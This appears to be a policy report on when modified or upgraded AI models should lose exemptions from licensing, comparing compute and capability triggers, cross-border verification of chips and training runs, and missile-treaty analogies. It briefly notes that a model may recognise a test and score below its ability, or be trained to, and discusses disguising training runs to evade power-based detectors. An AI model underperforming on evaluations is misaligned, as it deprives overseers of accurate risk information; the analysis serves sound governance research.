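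Taking away the original developer's exemption would achieve little once a model's weights are public. A duty on companies that sell the model with a powerful harness would address some of the risk, but it wouldn't cover people who combine the two privately. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* recommends thorough elicitation of a model's capabilities before its developer publishes the weights, since nobody can control the model afterwards. It is too late to do this for models published before a regime begins, but the advice still applies to any retrained version.

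A test result also becomes out of date because tools keep improving. An authority that found an exempt model harmless cannot rely on that finding two years later, even if the owner has not changed the weights.

### Forecasting a gain before training

A licence is meant to come before a dangerous model exists, but testers can measure a gain in capability only after training. By then somebody could steal the weights, and the owner's staff may use the model for months before any customer sees it. In a June progress report, METR (2026) considers regular assessments of a whole company more promising than assessments of one model at its public release. These would find an internal model sooner, but still only after training.

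The owner can forecast a model's performance by measuring how performance rises across smaller training runs, fitting a curve and extending it to the planned run. This works fairly well for average performance across many tasks when training methods stay the same, but much less well for one dangerous skill.

Even steady progress can produce a sudden rise in a score. On a benchmark that follows Epoch AI's formula with a slope of 4, a model that starts at 1% and gains 0.55 capability units with each upgrade would score:

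| Upgrade | Score | Gain from the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | |
| First | 8% | 7 points |
| Second | 45% | 37 points |
| Third | 88% | 43 points |

A forecaster who looked only at the first upgrade's score would expect about 16% after the second. Forecasting on the capability scale and then converting the result to a score avoids that mistake, but the forecaster still needs the right rate of progress. If the second upgrade brought 1.9 times the expected gain, the model would score 86% instead of 45%. METR's central estimate for the speed-up at Anthropic was also 1.9, so a forecast based on earlier years could have been wrong by about that factor.

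Anthropic's August report lists among its limitations the possibility that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale". Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, is more pessimistic. Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to put a confident limit on risk even a few months ahead, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might undermine human control.

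An owner also benefits from a low forecast, and the *DTE Energy* cases showed how hard it can be for a regulator to challenge one. An AI authority could check forecasts sooner than EPA can, because a developer can pause a long training run to test the model. The licensing rule could require tests at set points and require the developer to stop the run if a score exceeded the forecast by more than a stated margin. A low forecast would then make permission easier to get but a forced stop more likely, which would give the owner some reason to forecast realistically.

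Forecasts are useful for deciding which runs need close supervision, but they are too unreliable to justify approving a run in advance. They are also of little use for runs as short as s1's, which have no sensible point at which to pause. In those cases, it is simpler to let the owner train the model and require tests before anyone uses it, since a delay of a week or two is minor compared with abandoning a large run.

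### The case for measuring capability anyway

Most of these problems do not arise with a compute trigger. An owner can measure compute in advance, the model's behaviour cannot change the figure, and nobody outside the company can raise it. But lawmakers care about compute only because it tends to make models more capable. No practical compute threshold would catch s1, whereas even a mediocre before-and-after test would have given an authority a reason to look at it more closely.

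Owners also cannot hide every gain, because they want customers to know about their improvements. A company that reports a 3-point improvement to the authority but advertises a 20-point one would have to explain the difference. EPA's regulation similarly requires a plant owner's forecast to take account of what the company has told other regulators. This check is weaker for skills that companies do not advertise, such as biology that could help make a weapon, so testing should concentrate on those.

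Independent testers with full access can remove much of the owner's control over the result. If they hold both sets of weights, including a version that does not refuse, they can choose the harness, spend equal effort on each version and make sure the baseline is the registered one. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already accepted part of this by giving METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' raw reasoning for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

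Even when testers have full access to a model, it may behave differently because it recognises the test, and they may miss an ability that somebody else later brings out. Both errors usually make a model look weaker than it is. If the owner has had a fair chance to show the original model at its best, a large measured gain is therefore strong evidence of a real gain, but a small measured gain is much weaker evidence that the real gain is small. An authority can reasonably end an exemption after one well-run test finds a large gain, but it should not extend an exemption for years because a single test found no gain.

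## Checking either trigger across borders

A national authority that doubts a company's figures can order the company to hand over its weights and training logs. A foreign government cannot do this, and it may suspect that the company's own government is helping to hide an upgrade. It needs evidence that it can collect itself or that the other side would find hard to fake. Most of that evidence comes from chips and the buildings that house them when the trigger is compute, but a capability trigger requires somebody to test the model.

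### Finding the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten divide compute verification into locating existing chips, tracking new ones and making sure that monitored chips are not used for forbidden work. They do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues addresses this by giving both countries' inspectors access to the same sites. Within 120 days, each state would have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips and move it into a declared facility. The register would list each cluster's location and the type and number of its chips, with serial numbers where available. States would update it every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until officials had overseen its destruction, so a state could not pass off working chips as broken. Large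 data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned.

A state that suspects another could also request a challenge inspection at short notice. But a council has to approve these inspections by consensus, and its only members at first are the United States and China. So either country could apparently refuse an inspection on its own soil, which would raise suspicion without proving anything.

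New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. Three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, one Dutch company (ASML) makes the most advanced lithography machines, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced processors. China is building its own supply chain, which foreign inspectors would also have to cover.

Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten write that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Investigators may also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is.

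A government can look for undeclared sites by satellite without anyone's permission. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look unusual for a building of its size. In one test, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. A site a tenth as large uses the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and a site with 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre container.

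Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites with at least about 10,000 H100s are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them, but they cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. The 10,000 figure for unhidden sites rests on a single analysis, and intelligence agencies may well detect more.

### How large a cluster an upgrade needs

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP. They assume 8-bit numbers and half the chips' peak speed, which gives about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second for each chip. The time for any other run follows:

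Training time ≈ training compute ÷ (number of chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second)

Sixteen chips would therefore need about ten weeks for 10²³ FLOP and about twenty years for 10²⁵. The table repeats the calculation for larger clusters and lists what an outsider might notice.

| H100s | 10²² FLOP | 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Visible from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 10 weeks | 2 years | 20 years | Nothing distinctive |
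| 100 | 28 hours | 12 days | 17 weeks | 3 years | Nothing distinctive |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days | 17 weeks | Ordinary commercial cooling equipment |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days | Unusual cooling equipment and a 10-megawatt load |

Real runs would often take longer, because half of peak speed is an optimistic assumption, especially for reinforcement learning.

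For the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples, an upgrade that added a third to the original compute would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or two weeks on 10,000 chips. On 100 chips it would take almost four years, and by then the model would be out of date. The upgrade therefore needs a large cluster, which a foreign government has a fair chance of noticing.

A 3% threshold, low enough to catch post-training on the scale reported for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, would be about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the same model. An owner could reach it in 13 days on 1,000 chips, or in 18 weeks on the 100 chips that fit in a container. For the 8-billion-parameter model, an owner could reach even the one-third threshold in four weeks on those 100 chips. The s1 fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 chips. A threshold relative to the original compute is therefore hardest to check from outside when the original model is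 small.

Memory limits what an owner can do with a small cluster. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. The weights of the 400-billion-parameter model fill 800 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, and retraining all of them usually takes several times that much. Partly for this reason, the draft treaty limits unregistered clusters by memory as well as speed. But the owner could leave the original weights unchanged and train small extra components, which takes far less memory than full retraining.

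These figures will get worse for inspectors as training methods improve and thresholds have to fall. Koopmanschap and Barten expect searches for hidden sites to fail first, well before efforts to track new chips or monitor declared sites.

### Telling training from ordinary use

The owner of an exempt model already runs a large, lawful cluster to serve its customers, so it probably doesn't need a secret one to upgrade the model. Suppose it has declared a site with 10,000 H100s. At half of peak speed, the site can perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. Adding 3% to the 400-billion-parameter model's original compute would take about a third of 1% of that. Inspectors could therefore miss the upgrade even if they counted every chip and found the register accurate.

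They therefore need to know what the chips are doing. An arms-control inspector who finds an extra missile has found a violation, but a chip used for training looks the same as one used to serve customers, which the exemption is meant to let the owner keep doing. Scher and colleagues would have operators power down any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify, and Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort. Shutting down an exempt model would cut off the users that the exemption protects, so governments would be reluctant to do it over a doubt about 1% of a site's work.

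Training usually leaves a pattern in a site's electricity use. About once a second, the chips compute together and then exchange results, and power use rises and falls with each cycle. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a detector that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. An inspector could use it with a meter on the site's incoming cable and would not have to trust anything the operator controls. In simulations, the detector found at least 96% of training runs that the operator did not try to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Against the most effective disguise, it caught at least 87% of runs over a day. In small-scale experiments, training with that disguise took roughly two to three times as much compute, or more, to reach the same result.

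Those simulations suit a ban on large training runs better than a trigger for exempt models. The run the detector looks for accounts for 90% of the site's peak AI power. Every simulation, including those that count as innocent, also has four smaller training runs and four fine-tuning jobs in the background. Upgrading an exempt model could easily be one of those background jobs. The work also used no measurements from a real data centre, and other machinery with a similar rhythm can set off the detector.

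A sensor on each chip reveals more. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The method learns the pattern of current during permitted work, here answering queries and sitting idle, and flags anything different, so it needs no examples of forbidden training. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. When training alternated with ordinary use, it detected all 188 episodes, after a median delay of 3 seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

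This is impressive, but the method depends on the first recording. Leaving out a kind of permitted work causes constant false alarms, which soon show inspectors that something is wrong. But if the operator manages to include training in the recording, the monitor can later miss training. A distrustful state would have to supervise the recording closely, and probably repeat it whenever the operator changed its software. The experiment was also small, using one chip and a model with 168 million parameters.

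Even a perfect alarm for training would not be enough to check an input trigger. Owners of exempt models may do some training, so inspectors have to measure how much. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper bound on the computation a site could have performed without declaring it, given its power readings. The bound would have to be tight to help. For the site with 10,000 chips, an uncertainty of 1% of a year's computation is already three times the 3% threshold.

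Chips could instead record compute use themselves. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes secure hardware that issues a receipt for every job. An owner could show that none of its receipts covers forbidden training and that they add up to the site's full capacity, which leaves no room for undeclared work. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the receipts could also state how much reinforcement learning a model had received. A compute trigger requires almost exactly this information, and the owner could provide it without revealing its weights or data.

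But the hardware is still at an early stage of design, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes, and receipts cannot cover sites without it. Scher and colleagues estimate that robust versions of such chip mechanisms are two to five years away, and propose relying on on-site inspectors until then. Other research, such as *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), looks for ways to prove that a cluster ran nothing undeclared when there is no processor both sides trust. This research deals only with undeclared work, so inspectors would still have to determine whether the declared jobs were allowed.

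Reinforcement learning makes all of this harder. Most of the time is spent generating attempted answers, not updating the weights, according to *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026). On a power meter, this may look much like serving customers. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the two differ. Customers' requests arrive unpredictably and go to a model that stays fixed for long periods. In reinforcement learning, the developer starts each batch, repeats tasks from the same collection and keeps changing the model. An inspector would need access to the site's network or software to see most of these differences.

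*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that pre-training is easier to monitor because it tends to need the most compute. Exempt models have already been pre-trained, so verification is weaker for their further training than for the training of new models.

Changes to a model's architecture are even harder to see from outside. A developer can add a component that reads images, or lengthen the context, without a new building, and the brief training needed may be too small to notice. An inspector would need the model's configuration file to find the change. Under the draft treaty, the treaty body could also ask for copies of a model during the larger runs that inspectors approve, but runs up to 10²² FLOP would need no report. If a model is on sale, a foreign government can become a customer and check whether it accepts images or longer documents,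 but the owner can keep an upgraded version for its own staff.

### Testing another country's model

A foreign government can test published weights without anyone's cooperation. It can download the old and new versions, compare their configuration files, remove any refusals and run whatever tests it likes. Open-weight models are therefore the easiest to verify, even though they are the hardest to control. Beijing has been promoting open-source AI abroad, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, while the leading American companies mostly sell access to models on their own servers. American testers could therefore check many Chinese models in full, but Chinese testers would have to test most of the strongest American models as customers.

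Customers can sometimes prove a gain in capability but can never rule one out, because they can use only the version on sale, with its refusals in place, and the owner may have withdrawn the original. To check a capability trigger properly, a foreign tester needs to run both versions without refusals. The owner's government may well object, because this would give a rival a model that answers dangerous questions and perhaps a chance to copy the weights.

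The tester also has to know that the "original" is genuine, because an owner could supply a stronger model under the old name to make the gain look small. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file, solves most of this problem. The owner registers the hash of the original weights before the regime begins, which reveals nothing useful about the weights themselves. Years later, the tester recalculates the hash from the copy supplied, and any difference shows that the file has changed. A match proves that the file is the registered one, but not that customers were using it on the baseline date. A foreign government could check this roughly by recording the public model's answers to a few thousand questions at the time and later comparing them with the registered copy's answers.

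In such a test, the owner will want to keep its weights secret from the tester, and the tester will want to keep its questions secret from the owner. If the owner learns the questions in advance, it can train the new version to get them wrong. Questions about biological weapons are also sensitive in themselves, since a list of the steps that one government considers most difficult would help another government's weapons programme.

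The two sides could meet in a closed facility with no outside connection, where each inspects the equipment and only the agreed result leaves the building. They could also use secure hardware to run the test and sign the result. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates such attested evaluations as a principal tool for agreements between states but only a supporting one under domestic law. That seems right, because a domestic authority can usually demand access. An attested result would prove that a particular model got a certain score on a certain test, but not that the test brought out the model's best performance.

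States would have to agree on the test conditions in advance. On ARC-AGI-3, two honest national institutes could report scores for GPT-6 Astra that were 45 points apart just by allowing different amounts of reasoning, and each might suspect the other of bad faith. The protocol would have to fix the harness, the computation per question, the number of attempts and the time staff may spend improving the result. It would also need a rule for updating these conditions as tools improve. Even then, a model that recognises the test may score below its ability, and neither state could be sure that the other had not trained the model to do so.

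Allies are likely to be the first to check either trigger across borders, because governments that already share intelligence can exchange test questions and staff in a way that rivals cannot. *Beyond Training* uses the memorandum between the American and British AI safety institutes and the proposed International Network of AI Safety Institutes as its models for cooperation.

Private evaluators have gone further than governments in one respect, since several companies have given METR access to their most capable internal models. But those companies agreed to the access, and Anthropic kept the right to veto publication of one of METR's reviews. A foreign government could hardly accept a veto by the company it was checking, and it would find a veto by that company's own government even harder to accept.

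A rival's testers would also learn things unrelated to the trigger. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials support safety talks with China partly because the talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Beijing and Washington can each conclude that tests of their own models would give the other side similar insight.

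An international body could reduce this problem by testing models itself and telling other states only whether the gain exceeded the threshold. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty describes a similar body, which may test new models to update the compute thresholds. It can share summaries, but it must keep the details secret unless its director decides that releasing them is necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction. Under a capability trigger, such a body would have a harder job than MIRI gives it, because its test results would determine whether one company needed a licence. Governments would then fight over who ran the tests and who sat on the panel.

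*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) favours compute as the main trigger because compute is objective and tests can miss unknown dangers. Objectivity matters even more between rival countries than within one country. But for small upgrades, other countries can hardly check the compute figure, and the model owner's government may not allow a capability test.

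### How missile treaties defined a new missile

The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, usually called SALT II and negotiated in the 1970s, allowed each side to modernise its missiles but to test and deploy only one new type of light intercontinental missile. Missiles that had already flown by 1 May 1979 were exempt from that limit, so the negotiators needed a trigger to determine when an improved old missile became a new one.

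An agreed statement counted a missile as new if it had a different number of stages or a different type of propellant from the earlier missiles, or if its length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5%. Throw-weight, the weight of the warheads and related equipment that a missile carries, is the closest of these measures to capability. The others mostly describe how the missile is built, much as a layer count or a compute total describes a model. The 5% limit also applied to decreases, except when a missile was lighter only because it carried fewer warheads or decoys. An AI trigger needs a similar exception for models that have lost capability.

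Each side was to check the other by satellite and other "national technical means", and both promised not to interfere with this monitoring or deliberately hide things from it. A joint commission would discuss ambiguous cases. The US Senate never approved the treaty, though both governments said they would respect its limits.

In the 1980s, the Soviet Union named the SS-24 as its one new missile and then tested another, the SS-25. It said the SS-25 was a modernised version of the SS-13, a missile from the 1960s. The United States considered the SS-25 a second new type, mainly because it thought the throw-weight had risen by far more than 5%. The size of the increase depended on the SS-13's throw-weight, which the two governments disagreed about. American analysts had to estimate it from old and incomplete observations.

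A narrow limit is of little use when the baseline is uncertain. If the old missile could carry 500 kilograms, give or take 10%, and the new one carries exactly 540, the change could be anything from a 2% fall to a 20% rise. The commission could discuss such a case for years but had no power to settle it.

Other provisions of SALT II handled baselines better. Each side could enlarge the volume of a missile silo by up to 32% during modernisation, measured from the silo's size on 26 May 1972 or on the day it became operational, whichever was later, so several small enlargements would count together towards the limit. For the one new type of missile each side was allowed, the baseline was the missile as it was at its twenty-fifth test launch, or at the last launch before deployment if that came sooner. Each side had to notify the other of that launch, so both would know which tests set the baseline.

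The owner of an AI model can keep its original weights unchanged and run them again on any new test, whereas nobody in 1983 could measure the SS-13 missile as it had been in the 1960s. The weights can help settle a dispute only if the owner registered and preserved them before it began.

START I, signed by the two countries in 1991, was less sensitive to throw-weight. An increase of 21% or more made a missile a new type only if the length of its first stage had also changed by at least 5%. Inspectors can measure length directly, whereas throw-weight depends on what a missile carries in flight tests and how analysts interpret those tests. Requiring both changes made a false accusation less likely. But it also let a state raise throw-weight substantially through better fuel or lighter materials and still classify the missile as an existing type, provided that no other measure crossed its own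 limit. An AI rule that counted a capability gain only when the owner had also added substantial compute would have the same gap, and s1 would not trigger it.

START I also guarded against states that tested a missile below its full ability. The treaty counted a new type of missile as carrying at least the largest number of warheads with which it had flown. For some new types, it also set a minimum based on weight:

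Minimum warheads ≈ 40% of throw-weight ÷ weight of the lightest warhead, rounded down

For a missile with a throw-weight of 1,100 kilograms and a lightest warhead of 100 kilograms, the formula gives 4.4, so the missile would count as carrying at least four warheads, even if its owner had tested it with only one. An AI regime could likewise presume some minimum gain from a large amount of added compute, whatever the tests showed.

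START I required each side to share almost all the data its missiles transmitted during test flights, and any equipment needed to read it. The nearest equivalent for AI would be the complete records of a capability test, including the failed attempts and the settings. A foreign expert could learn much more from those than from a final score. But the missile rules worked only because the two governments had agreed to hundreds of inspections, which took decades to negotiate.

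### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China agreed on new AI safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, as Chow reports, and held a first round by late September. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence" and the Chinese State Council calls it AI. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two presidents had agreed on the American term. A treaty would have to settle which term applies, because "superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people, and a rule about it might not cover an upgraded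 older model.

In October, officials were discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of the next summit, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). When the presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump said they had agreed that some joint guardrails were needed but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI under human control.

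A dialogue and an incident channel do not give either country a way to count the other's chips or test its models. In MIRI's suggested path to a treaty, early steps include secure channels between officials, regular disclosures about advanced models and advance notice of large training runs. Later steps include negotiating verifiable limits and jointly testing methods for checking them. The two governments could take a smaller step now by exchanging hashes of their companies' existing models. This would reveal almost nothing about the models, and it would be much harder to do convincingly once a dispute about an upgrade had begun.

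## Rules that combine compute and capability

A compute trigger misses upgrades that need little training, and a capability trigger misses gains that testers fail to bring out. Lawmakers can use each measure to make up for some of the other's errors. There are five main ways to combine them:

- Both required. The exemption ends only if the owner has added enough compute and tests show a large enough gain. The Clean Air Act's test of a change plus an increase in emissions works this way, as did START I's paired rule on throw-weight and length.
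- Either sufficient. The exemption ends if the owner crosses the compute threshold or if tests show a large enough gain.
- Compute as a screen. Crossing the compute threshold leads to a capability test, and only the test can end the exemption.
- Compute as a presumption. Crossing the compute threshold ends the exemption unless the owner proves that the model has not become much more capable.
- Retesting at fixed intervals. The authority tests every exempt model on set dates, whatever its owner has reported.

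### An invented example

In this invented example, owners make 100 modifications to exempt models, of which 10 are dangerous. The compute trigger catches 60% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 20% of the other 90. Capability tests catch 70% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flag 10% of the other 90.

If the two measures' errors are independent, both miss a dangerous modification with probability 0.4 × 0.3, or 12%. Requiring a full licence when either trigger is met therefore catches 88% of dangerous modifications, while requiring one only when both are met catches 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%.

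| Rule | Dangerous modifications caught, out of 10 | Harmless modifications flagged, out of 90 | Capability tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 6.0 | 18.0 | None |
| Both required, or compute as a screen | 4.2 | 1.8 | 24 |
| Either sufficient | 8.8 | 25.2 | 76 |
| Screen with a lower compute threshold | 6.3 | 4.5 | 54 |
| Compute as a presumption | 5.4 | 9.0 | Up to 24 |
| Retesting at fixed intervals, first round | 7.0 | 9.0 | 100 |

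A screen gives the same result as requiring both, because either way a modification has to cross the compute threshold and fail the test. But a screen can use a lower compute threshold. The fourth row is based on an assumed threshold that catches 90% of the dangerous modifications but also flags half of the harmless ones. The tests then clear most of the harmless modifications that were flagged.

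A presumption's results depend on how hard it is to rebut. The table's figures rest on the assumption that owners rebut it for half of the harmless modifications above the threshold and a tenth of the dangerous ones. No matter how hard it is to rebut, a presumption can't catch more modifications than a compute threshold alone, because it applies only above that threshold.

A second round of retesting would raise the catch from 7.0 to 9.1 if its errors were independent of the first round's, but a test that missed a gain once will often miss it again. Retesting is also slow. With tests every six months, an owner could sell a dangerous upgrade for an average of three months before the authority examined it.

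Requiring a full licence when either trigger is met, rather than only when both are, catches 4.6 more dangerous modifications and adds 23.4 false alarms, or about five for each extra catch. The change is worthwhile if missing a dangerous modification does more than about five times as much harm as a false alarm. For catastrophic risks it probably does, especially if a false alarm means a week of tests for the owner rather than a full licence application.

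### When the two measures fail together

Errors are rarely independent. If compute catches a share p of the dangerous modifications, tests catch a share q, and r is the correlation between the two results, then:

Share caught by both = p × q + r × √(p × (1 − p) × q × (1 − q))

If one trigger catches a share p of models and the other catches a share q, an "either" rule catches p + q minus the share caught by both. For a given p and q, more overlap therefore means that an "either" rule catches fewer models and a "both" rule catches more. The same formula applies to false alarms.

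| Overlap between the two measures | Either: caught | Either: false alarms | Both: caught | Both: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least possible | 10.0 | 27.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| None beyond chance | 8.8 | 25.2 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 7.7 | 19.8 | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| Greatest possible | 7.0 | 18.0 | 6.0 | 9.0 |

In the last row, adding a compute trigger to capability tests under an "either" rule doubles the number of harmless modifications flagged and catches no additional dangerous ones.

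Upgrades like s1 reduce the overlap between what the two measures miss, because they use almost no compute but bring gains that ordinary tests can show. Deliberate evasion increases the overlap, because an owner that hides a training run in an affiliate's data centre is also likely to put little effort into testing the retrained model. Figures that assume the two measures fail independently are therefore probably too optimistic about the owners who most need watching. An authority can reduce the overlap by getting its evidence from different people, for example by taking compute records from the data-centre operator and having outside evaluators run the tests.

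### A compute threshold plus a review of risks

In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose that a company that modifies another developer's general-purpose model should become the provider of the modified model under the AI Act if it either crosses the one-third compute threshold or finds, through a "consequence scan", that the modification has created or worsened a major risk. In a consequence scan, the company works through how the change could affect everyone concerned. The method comes from failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers use to rank possible failures by how severe, likely and hard to detect they are.

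Hacker and Holweg considered two simpler rules. The first would treat all fine-tuning as substantial until thorough tests showed that the risks had not materially changed, but many smaller companies could not carry out such tests. The second would rely on compute alone, but a little fine-tuning on bad data can change a model's behaviour a great deal. They accept a threshold as high as a third only because the scan always accompanies it.

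The scan also covers changes that involve no training. A company that lets a model look up documents in an ordinary business archive does not become a provider, but it might if the documents come from a nuclear oversight agency. Fine-tuning on well-chosen industrial data usually passes the scan. Fine-tuning on hate speech fails, however little compute the company uses, and so does altering the weights to remove a model's refusals. This is an advantage over a capability test, which could miss the removal of refusals.

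Some dangerous changes would still fall outside the rule. In one of the paper's cases, a maintenance assistant looks up outdated machine manuals, and a worker could die as a result. Hacker and Holweg would leave this to liability law and the rules on high-risk systems, because the fault lies in the choice of documents, and tests of the model might not reveal it.

The main weakness for exempt models is that the scan is the company's own forecast. A reviewer who read s1's thousand training questions would probably have seen nothing dangerous, so s1 could have passed both parts of the test. The scan is better at detecting harmful content than at detecting a general rise in ability.

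Once either part of the test points to a substantial modification, the company becomes a provider unless it produces "extensive evidence to the contrary". For training on human or AI feedback, Hacker and Holweg would treat the company as a provider until it had evidence that the risks were stable. They also want lawmakers to create duties between the full set and none. A company making a substantial modification would have to evaluate the risks before release, in proportion to the change. After a minor modification, a company could release the model once it had done and documented its own analysis. Neither company would need an authority's approval before release.

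Under their proposal for a voluntary repository of original models, a court would also presume that the fault lay in the original if a modified model caused harm and the original developer had deposited no reference copy. The developer could rebut this with documents, or by letting a neutral third party examine the model confidentially. A licensing law could similarly presume a large gain in capability when an owner cannot produce the registered original weights.

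### A new filing after a 20% rise

McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, combine more measures but attach a much lighter duty to them. Developers would have to enter advanced models in a national register before releasing them to the public. They could group similar models into a family and would have to make a complete new filing only when a version exceeded the family's most capable one by about 20% in any of these:

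- the number of parameters
- the compute used for training and retraining
- the amount of training data
- the score on a test of a dangerous ability, such as helping with cyberattacks.

A developer could also have to file again if its model reaches a fixed score, for instance 80% on a test of whether the model can copy itself and adapt without human help. For smaller changes, the developer would report only the new version's name.

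The measures overlap by design. A version with 10% more parameters and 10% more data takes about 21% more compute, so it needs a new filing. The capability measure is the least developed, and McKernon and colleagues concede that reliable capability tests did not yet exist. A model that already scores above 83% cannot improve by a fifth, so only the fixed score could trigger a new filing.

If a version reported only by name can become the family's new high point, developers could also split an upgrade into parts. The baseline should therefore be the last complete filing.

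Time is also a trigger, because training methods keep improving. A family would have to close to new versions after a set period, which the proposal gives as two years in one place and three in another. Developers would also check their entries twice a year, because they might have weakened a model's security or opened new ways to use it without changing the model itself.

Developers would have an incentive to put all their models into one family to avoid new filings. To discourage this, McKernon and colleagues propose that every version in a family meet the strictest requirement that applies to any of them. Adding a powerful model to a family of weak ones would then bring the weak ones under the same rules.

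The proposal also exempts existing models. Its suggested entry thresholds, one of which is 10²⁶ FLOP, would exclude every model released before 2024.

The developer must report accurately but does not have to prove that its model is safe, and can release the model as soon as it files. Governments would enforce the duty with fines based on turnover and by requiring businesses to check that the models they use are on the register. Because a false alarm leads only to some paperwork, an "either" rule with thresholds as low as 20% is reasonable here. The same thresholds would be very expensive if each new filing meant applying for a licence.

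### A presumption that the provider can rebut

The AI Act attaches much heavier duties to its compute threshold. It presumes that a model above 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. But when submitting its notification, the provider may argue that its model is an exception, supported by benchmark results or forecasts from smaller training runs.

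The European Commission places the burden of proof on the provider. It will accept only well-supported arguments that "manifestly" call the presumption into question, and it considers how far the model exceeds the threshold. Safeguards do not help a provider's case, because a model that needs them still poses the risk they are meant to reduce.

A provider that contests the presumption must still meet its duties, which apply from the moment the model meets the threshold and end only when the Commission tells the provider that it has accepted the arguments. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must show the provider a draft decision and hear its reply. The provider of a dangerous model therefore cannot postpone its duties by prolonging the argument, but any delay also means that the provider of a harmless model must comply for longer.

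If the facts behind an acceptance change substantially, the provider must notify the Commission again, and the Commission can then reverse its decision. A similar rule would suit exempt models well, since a finding that one upgrade added little capability doesn't show how much the next will add.

The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if it concludes that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. The duties begin when the Commission informs the provider, who must wait at least six months before requesting a reassessment and must then offer new reasons. The Act therefore has an "either" rule in which the burden of proof is on the provider above the threshold and on the authority below it. This division is sensible for exempt models as well. Owners that make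 small changes would not have to prove anything, but the authority could still act if its own tests found another model like s1.

One part of the European rule would work badly for exempt models. The Commission treats "the most advanced models" as a moving standard, so a model can drop out of the category as others overtake it. Hacker and Holweg argue for a fairly stable standard, because a model's risks do not shrink when a stronger model appears. A stable standard would suit exempt models much better, because under a moving one the owner of a 2024 model could greatly improve it and still rebut the presumption by pointing to the stronger models of 2026.

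### Reassessment after growth or after a set time

Developers' own safety policies have used triggers based on both measured gains and time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a comprehensive assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed this way. A model met that standard if its gain on automated tests in risky fields was equivalent to a fourfold rise in effective compute, or if it had accumulated six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements.

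Effective compute adjusts training compute for better methods:

Growth in effective compute = growth in training compute × growth in training efficiency

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the example of a developer that uses three times as much compute with methods three times as efficient, which raises its effective compute ninefold. If that took a year at a steady pace, a fourfold rise would take about seven and a half months, so the six-month limit would come first.

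Heim and Koessler regard effective compute as a better proxy for risk than plain compute, but much harder to measure. A developer has to infer the gain in efficiency from how well its models perform, so the measurement has most of the problems of a capability test. Anthropic used calendar time for fine-tuning because it had no good way to estimate how much fine-tuning improvements added. The best argument for including calendar time in any trigger is that it requires no such estimate.

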